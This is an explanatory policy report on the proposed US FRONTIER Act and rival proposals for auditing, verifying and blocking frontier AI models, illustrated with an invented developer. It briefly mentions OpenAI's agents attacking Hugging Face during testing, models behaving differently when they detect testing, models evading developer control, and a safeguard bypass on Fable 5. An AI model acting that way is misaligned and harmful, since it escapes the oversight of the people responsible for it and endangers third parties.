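The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

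Heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
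| Who does the review | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company | For the assessment, only a federally licensed IVO |
| Start | One year after the bill becomes law | For the assessment, one year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence |

A company belongs to a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, raised $15 billion from investors and spent $12 billion of it on AI but had no revenue yet. It would fall into neither tier, however dangerous its models were, though California's ASSURE Act would cover it.

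A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

### The yearly compliance audit

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the bill would fix two weaknesses in the Illinois law. Auditors would have the right to question staff and examine systems as well as documents. The framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would write within 180 days. If those requirements ruled out simple quizzes, Larkfield could no longer satisfy the law with fifty textbook biology questions.

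The fines are larger too, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Larkfield earned an extra $9 million by releasing its fourth model early, while the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court that treated the release as a nine-day violation could fine Larkfield $9 million, which would cancel the gain.

The bill does not make clear whether officials could read the whole audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to the report with the developer's redactions, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publishing. AVERI supports the bill but wants Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

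### How a verifier would get and lose a licence

An organisation applying to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would explain which tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would recommend corrections and check that developers made them. It would also name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. An applicant without biologists could subcontract the assessment of bioweapons risks to a specialist laboratory, but would remain responsible for the result.

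Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry, even though its clients would be a handful of AI companies. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of income, but it doesn't require pooled funding or stop developers from choosing their own IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them.

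The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was adequate "to ensure" that the models it assessed met the bill's safety standard. No known set of tests can ensure that a frontier model is safe enough, so this requirement, read literally, is close to impossible to meet. A strict official might license nobody, and the adequacy assessments would then never begin, because the duty to hire an IVO depends on the first licence. An official who wanted the system to work would have to accept the best available methods as adequate.

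The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change compromised its independence from the industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- The IVO failed in its other duties under the bill.
- Models it had verified did not meet the safety standard.

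As an exception to the last ground, an IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed only because the developer hadn't made that correction.

### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield grows enough to enter the upper tier and hires an IVO. The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and examines models that only employees use. In March it finds that a skilled user could get around the model's bioweapons filters, and it recommends stronger ones. It has to send its report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, which makes it harder for Larkfield to get the finding softened first.

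Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that would be enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Larkfield must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. Officials can read the full version and challenge excessive redactions. If the IVO concludes in May that new evidence has overturned its March findings, it has a week to send a supplementary report.

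Larkfield might still refuse to install the stronger filters. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not submitting required reports, but none expressly for failing the safety standard or rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary could write regulations requiring some corrections, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if the danger were imminent. Otherwise, the main risks to Larkfield would be bad publicity and later lawsuits.

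### What would keep verifiers honest

The rules on revocation give an IVO a good reason to put problems in writing. It can keep its licence if it reports a weakness and recommends an adequate correction, even if Larkfield does nothing, but if it stays silent to please Larkfield, it risks losing all its clients at once. A nervous IVO might list dozens of trivial weaknesses to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

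How well the threat of losing a licence works depends on how likely officials are to notice bad work. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and the IVO earns $1 million a year from Larkfield, which it can keep as a client only by being lenient. Its leniency raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If officials revoke licences only after a catastrophe, being lenient costs the IVO an average of $45,000 a year, far less than it earns from Larkfield. If officials also had a 5% chance each year of catching lenient work before anything went wrong, the average cost would rise to about $2.5 million, and the IVO would do better to be strict.

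The bill would let officials look for bad work in advance. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to try to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. A different result would not by itself prove that the first IVO had been lenient. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one's licence because its clients would struggle to find a replacement.

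Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone showed by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A business that lost only money could not sue it. The argument for immunity is that no small organisation could pay a claim for billions of dollars or insure against one, so few would apply for a licence without it. The immunity makes the Under Secretary's checks more important, because victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless.

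### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The bill's safety standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it by reducing the risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose an IVO expects Larkfield's new model to bring people $500 million in benefits, but also considers a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. That damage is equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million per life, which is close to the figures US agencies use when they assess safety rules. One simple way to weigh the disaster against the benefits is to multiply the damage by its probability.

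| Estimated probability of the disaster | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Benefits are 50 times the risk |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Benefits are five times the risk |
| 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | Benefits and risk are equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Risk is twice the benefits |

The model passes easily at 1 in 100,000 and fails at 1 in 1,000, although neither the model nor the possible disaster has changed.

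Nobody can measure such a probability well. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 from experience alone would therefore take about 3,000 model-years without a disaster (ten models used for one year count as ten model-years), and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the bill's compute threshold in May 2026, and data from old models would be weak evidence about new ones anyway. Tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but they rarely produce a probability. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but that description could fit either of Larkfield's two numbers.

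The benefits are also uncertain, partly because the bill doesn't specify what to count. Larkfield's model might bring $20 billion in total benefits but only $500 million more than the models people already use. If the IVO counted all $20 billion, the model would pass even with a 1 in 100 chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. Few people would accept that risk, especially those who never used the model. But the IVO could choose a method that gave catastrophes extra weight, because the bill doesn't require it to multiply probability by damage.

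A developer could also meet the standard without taking a cheap precaution. In an earlier example, Larkfield's model caused $100 million of expected damage a year, and a $10 million precaution would have halved it. If the model's yearly benefits were $500 million, Larkfield would meet the standard with or without the precaution. S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required reasonable care, so a court could have considered whether skipping the precaution was careless.

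### The case for a broad standard

A precise rule would soon be outdated, as Anthropic's quick biology tests were. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could, without waiting for Congress, replace a test that was no longer useful. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

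Weighing benefits also avoids a rule that no useful model could meet. A model that finds software vulnerabilities might help an attacker, but it might also help thousands of hospitals fix their systems first. An IVO that considered only the danger would prevent hospitals from using the model.

People can sometimes apply the standard without agreeing on the probability. In the example with $500 million in benefits, the model passes at any estimate below 1 in 2,000, so an expert who estimates 1 in a million and one who estimates 1 in 10,000 would both pass it. Near the break-even point, the calculation would at least show which question decides the verdict. If an IVO had to write down its estimate, the Under Secretary and other experts would also have a specific figure to challenge.

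These are good reasons to let experts use their judgment, but not to let each IVO choose its own way of weighing catastrophes. If one IVO usually estimated 1 in 100,000 where another estimated 1 in 1,000, Larkfield would hire the first. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common method and a published range of estimates. A wrong verdict would also do less harm than in a licensing system, because a developer that failed the standard could normally keep its model available.

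### Which state laws the bill would override

The bill would use preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: public disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still pass and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, as well as laws on child safety, the use of AI and government purchasing.

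| State law or proposal | Likely effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports under California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Overridden |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Overridden |
| Proposed evaluations in Massachusetts and accredited verifiers in New York | Blocked |
| Resident evaluators under California's ASSURE Act | Blocked |
| State orders to suspend a model under the ASSURE Act | Unclear, because the three areas don't mention them |
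| Whistleblower protections | Kept |
| California's register of auditors | Probably kept, because it regulates auditors and not developers |
| New York City's audits of hiring software | Kept |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI under older, general laws | Probably kept |

The word "new" could cause a dispute. California might argue that S.B. 53 imposes nothing new because it has been in force since January 2026. But the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing ones.

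The timing is a more serious problem. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, because the bill sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, California could not enforce the safety plans that companies have already published under S.B. 53. The adequacy assessments would start even later, if at all. AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, which would solve this problem without giving up a national standard.

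The bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but would last longer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a three-year limit in the draft, whereas the bill sets no expiry date. The bill also omits the whistleblower protection in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026). State protections would survive, but employees in states without them would gain none from the bill, even though an IVO would depend on their honesty.

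### Who accepts the trade

Supporters think national oversight is worth the loss of state rules, partly because it would spare scarce evaluators from duplicating work for several states. States would also keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general could ask to receive the reports and could sue developers for violations, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

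The narrower wording won over at least one opponent, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. According to *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the group opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far, but now calls the revised bill the best proposal so far. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. Trahan's office collected both endorsements, so they don't show how common this view is.

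Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats came out against the June draft within days. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing.

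The July bill largely answers the complaint about those other laws, but its rules on catastrophic risk are still a federal ceiling. If the IVOs proved too lenient, Massachusetts could not require its own evaluations, and everyone would have to wait for Congress to act. States have adapted quickly so far. Illinois added audits less than a year after California chose disclosure. Preemption would be easier to defend if it began when the federal duties did and expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

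### Whether OpenAI's support shows regulatory capture

OpenAI endorsed the bill, which adds to the suspicion that large AI companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can favor large companies by adding fixed costs, such as lawyers and auditors, that they can pay more easily than startups can.

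The costs in this bill don't fit that explanation well. A company needs no audit until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and a $1 million audit would then add about 0.3% to its average yearly spending. Only companies that have spent at least $10 billion would need an IVO, so OpenAI would be supporting a requirement that doesn't apply to most of its smaller rivals. If OpenAI wanted to use the bill against startups, it would have more reason to ask for lower thresholds. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, similarly stresses in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies.

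Avoiding stricter state laws is a more plausible commercial motive. OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 and wants states to follow Illinois instead of Massachusetts. The FRONTIER Act would block the Massachusetts evaluations and the resident evaluators proposed in California. That would help OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI. The motive also can't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour, since the company asked California to strengthen S.B. 53 in August.

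A company's endorsement is weak evidence about whom a bill helps, because the company might expect the rules to hurt its rivals, prefer them to something worse, want a better reputation, or believe that the risks are real. The bill's text is better evidence, and it suggests that capture is more likely to come from how the law is carried out than from its thresholds. Developers would choose and pay the IVOs, and they employ many of the people the Under Secretary would need for advice. Few members of the public would read the detailed regulations that define the safety standard, but developers' lobbyists would comment on them. Having officials assign IVOs and barring IVO staff from moving straight to a client would reduce the risk of capture more than rejecting every bill that OpenAI supports.

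### Other objections, and where the bill stands

The trade groups' complaint about the lack of auditors and standards applies even more to adequacy assessments than to the Illinois audits. The bill partly addresses it by delaying those assessments until a licensed IVO is available, but compliance audits would begin after a year whether or not there were enough auditors.

One critic from the accounting profession thinks the bill isn't strict enough. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. It doesn't specify what a developer must record while training or testing a model, so the developer may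 not have logged the evidence an IVO needs. The Under Secretary could address this in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

The bill also raises concerns about government power and secrecy. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide which organisations could judge the largest AI companies, so an administration could favour verifiers that shared its politics. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and an IVO would not have to consider what might go wrong when the military used a model. The Commerce Department would not have to release the full assessments under freedom of information requests, so the public would have to rely on the redacted versions.

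Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, admits that the bill is not perfect but argues that Congress needs one that can pass. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

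## Proposals to let government block a model's release

A developer that failed an adequacy assessment under the FRONTIER Act could normally keep its model available. But an emergency power in the bill would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to stop selling, using or even training a model. Three other American proposals since 2025 would let the government block a model in some circumstances. The main disagreement is over whether officials should have to persuade a judge first.

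### Four ways to stop a model

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earliest of the four, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model until they had complied, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. But the bill would not require models to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a terrible result, unless Congress later adopted the permanent system that the Energy Secretary would have to propose within about a year.

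Anthropic (2026) published a menu of options in June, called the Advanced AI Framework. A government agency could act after any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

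The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The first three violations concern whether a proper check took place, so the agency could act on them without estimating any risk itself.

The fourth proposal is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court's order could last 45 days.

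| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer has not complied with federal testing | One of four listed violations | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| Who blocks the model | The law itself, until the developer complies | An agency, possibly only through a court | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
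| Burden of proof | Developer must take part, but need not prove safety | Agency must identify a violation | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Commerce must persuade the judge |
| Time limit | None while the developer fails to comply | Optional limit on provisional measures | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | 45 days |
| Appeal | No special procedure | Fast court review | Hearing at Commerce, then a court after the final order | A judge decides before the block starts |

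The FRONTIER Act and the draft bill set the same thresholds for harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), but their triggers differ. The draft bill requires an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act once the risk existed, even if the disaster might be years away, which makes the power easier to use than the word "emergency" suggests.

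### Voluntary testing under the June executive order

The Trump administration chose a lighter approach. In early June 2026 the president signed an executive order that calls for companies to voluntarily give the government access to AI models before release, Quartz reports. Many Democrats called the order insufficient. In May, while planning the order, officials told the New York Times that intelligence and cybersecurity agencies might oversee the reviews. The government would see models early but could not block their release, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* describes the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

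MLex (2026) reported that by September the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details of these assessments private. The administration has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could publish who does the testing, how long it takes and how many companies have taken part without revealing them. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the programme checks every important model or hardly any.

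Secrecy also hurts the companies, because a developer that doesn't know what officials consider dangerous can't fix the problem in advance. And a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test when the same government can punish it in other ways.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

In an essay that June, also called "Policy on the AI Exponential", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for going well beyond voluntary testing, to regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. A qualified third party would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer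 Protection, he wrote that if models did not meet high standards, "their release should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

Anthropic had been more cautious in March 2024. It expected the law to require some third-party testing eventually, but wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and wanted industry, government and academics to try out a system first. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, cites rapid progress as the reason for going further. A few years earlier, models could barely write code, but Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

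The comparison with aircraft works well in some respects. Only a few companies make large airliners or frontier models, the products are expensive, and a company that rushes can endanger people who had no say in its decisions. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of one type when it finds a fault, much as a government might suspend a model.

The comparison with aircraft certification works less well for testing. Decades of crash investigations have taught engineers how aircraft fail, and the FAA has turned much of that knowledge into exact rules. A large airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A model can also behave differently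 when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft structures. Even with exact rules and a century of experience, the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which then had two fatal crashes linked to a flaw in its design.

An aircraft design also changes less often than an AI model. The FAA approves a design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for significant changes. An AI company may change a model's filters, tools or training every few weeks. The same model might also be harmless as a chatbot but dangerous as an agent with internet access and a company's passwords. A regulator would therefore have to decide which version it was approving and which changes needed a new review.

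Aviation law is stricter about test flights than most AI proposals are about models used inside a company before release. A manufacturer normally needs an experimental certificate before it can test-fly a new aircraft, and must fly it over open water or thinly populated areas. An AI law that followed aviation closely would therefore regulate the test environment as well as the release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and some of Anthropic's incidents also happened during evaluations. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover development and internal use, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal ban applies only to deployment.

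Amodei's examples also cover two kinds of regulation. Airliners and new drugs need approval before sale, but American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. While tests of frontier models are this unreliable, a recall-style power is more practical than a licence, because officials would have to identify a specific danger, whereas a licence would require the company to prove that there was no serious danger.

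Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the recall system, and would make it much harder for the government to keep a model off the market than the essay's proposal would. The essay argued that a model that didn't meet high standards should not be on the market, while the draft would let it stay there until Commerce convinces a judge that a catastrophe is imminent.

### The block that had already happened

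The US government blocked a frontier model before Congress passed any law for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included foreign nationals in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

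The government was concerned about a way to bypass safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order. Export controls traditionally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to people who merely use a model.

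On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The next day the company began restoring access to the models, which had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

This doesn't prove that the government abused its power, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unusually capable and officials may have had evidence they could not publish. But outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the order, or whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way. Politico reported that the decision came "in a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives.

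In the shutdown, officials used export law to block a model, with no rules written for AI. Opponents of a proposed blocking law often compare it with a government that has no such power, but the government already has one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues for a formal system on the grounds that the government can already take a model down first and argue later, but does so in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

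### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had reason to worry about how officials would use a blocking power. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these actions and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

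The government cited security concerns. According to Lawfare's summary, it distrusted Anthropic and feared that undisclosed limits in the company's products, built to reflect the company's own moral views, could endanger soldiers and civilians. A military that depends on a supplier's software has an interest in knowing whether the supplier might restrict it during an operation. That is a reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

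Courts in California and Washington reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government during contract negotiations. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

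The rulings concern two designations under different statutes, so both can stand. Anthropic got temporary relief in one court within about a month but lost in the other after about half a year, even though both cases came from the same dispute. This suggests that courts offer real but unreliable protection against a government that cites national security.

The dispute is strong evidence that officials may use broad security powers against a company they disagree with. It is weaker evidence about how they would use the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary would have to identify a particular model and a risk of mass casualties or huge damage. The Pentagon's concern about a supplier's reliability would not meet that test. But the bill would not have stopped the designation, because a ban on buying from a company doesn't require the company to withdraw a model.

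### Error, delay and free speech

Even honest officials would sometimes block a safe model. In the previous example, Larkfield's model brought people $500 million in benefits. If those benefits arrive evenly over a year, a 45-day block costs about $62 million. Suppose the block would certainly prevent any disaster during those 45 days. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the block is worth its cost only if the chance of one in that period is above 6%. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, a chance of about 1 in 16,000 is enough. Officials who can't estimate such chances will make mistakes in both directions, but the public will notice the loss of a useful model more easily than the prevention of a disaster.

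Delay can also make people less safe. A three-month block may do more harm than good if it deprives hospitals of a vulnerability-finding model while attackers use a slightly weaker one they have downloaded. A partial block could reduce this problem. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows orders limited to certain users, purposes or safeguards, so the Secretary could suspend public access to a model while keeping it available to vetted hospitals.

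Critics also object that blocking a model restricts speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, citing the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without public explanation. American courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech before it is published. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer that publishes its model's weights could rely on that ruling, though weights are less obviously expressive than code that people can read. The government could more easily defend an order aimed at what a model does, such as carrying out cyberattacks, than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

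Blocking a release also raises a due process concern, because a company could lose its main product before any neutral person had heard its side. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining before a hearing. But that law provided a quick review afterwards, so the case supports a brief emergency block better than a long one.

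### How quickly a court could review an order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order without a full technical assessment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided the danger left no time. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would have to show the developer the evidence behind the order.

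This means the Secretary would be reviewing their own order. A federal court generally couldn't review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, which might take 45 days. If Commerce had used this procedure against Fable 5 on 12 June, the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. Anthropic might have had no ruling from a court, or even from Commerce, before the government actually lifted the restrictions.

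The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. But Anthropic won in California by showing that officials had used their powers to retaliate against it. A company making that argument about a provisional order might not be challenging the section or the Secretary's authority, so the government could argue that the company had to wait. Congress could fix this by adding claims about individual orders to the exception.

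The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have assessed the risk differently. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed them by making a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary could renew an order any number of times.

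Other safeguards would make abuse easier to detect. The Secretary would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. But provisional orders, which officials could issue with the least evidence, would not have to be published.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one behind the June shutdown of Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. Officials could still cite another ground, such as keeping advanced technology away from foreign governments.

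### Whether a court should decide first

Anthropic's draft would give companies much more protection. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since it would be Commerce's whole case, but a developer's lawyers could use the one-sided wording to argue that orders should have to meet a stricter test.

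Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the basic idea in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He said courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, and apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial. He also agreed that the standard couldn't be so high that officials never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should block first and go to court afterwards.

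American workplace safety law shows that asking a judge need not be slow. A court can order an employer to remove an imminent danger without hearing the employer first, though the order lasts at most five days. The bigger difficulty is proving the danger, because a judge who can understand a photograph of a collapsing trench in minutes may need days of expert testimony to decide whether a way around a model's filters would help someone build a weapon.

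Suppose that one Friday evening officials learn that people are sharing a trick that makes Larkfield's released model give detailed help with a dangerous virus. The four proposals would work very differently:

- Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Larkfield has already cooperated with the tests, so the ban on deployment doesn't apply.
- Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to wait for Larkfield or its evaluator to find a significant risk if lawmakers chose the option that stops it from relying on its own assessment.
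- Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that night. Ignoring the order could cost Larkfield $10 million a day, and executives who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.
- Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare its case and find a judge over the weekend. It might succeed, but the model would stay available until it did.

Larkfield would probably disable the model voluntarily if officials showed it the evidence. The legal power matters most when the company disagrees or would lose a lot of money, and a judge is likely to need more time in those cases.

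The evaluators might not provide much warning either. Both the FRONTIER Act and the draft would give them up to 72 hours to report an imminent danger after concluding that one exists. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so it could have ended before a report was due. An emergency order would have been more useful for keeping OpenAI from restarting its agents before it had repaired the test environment.

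The draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Cimino said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft might not have prevented the shutdown that Anthropic had most reason to fear, but would still have taken a power away from the states.

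After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later in October, the company told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a federal bill. Bot Mutiny reports that Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than those talks have produced.

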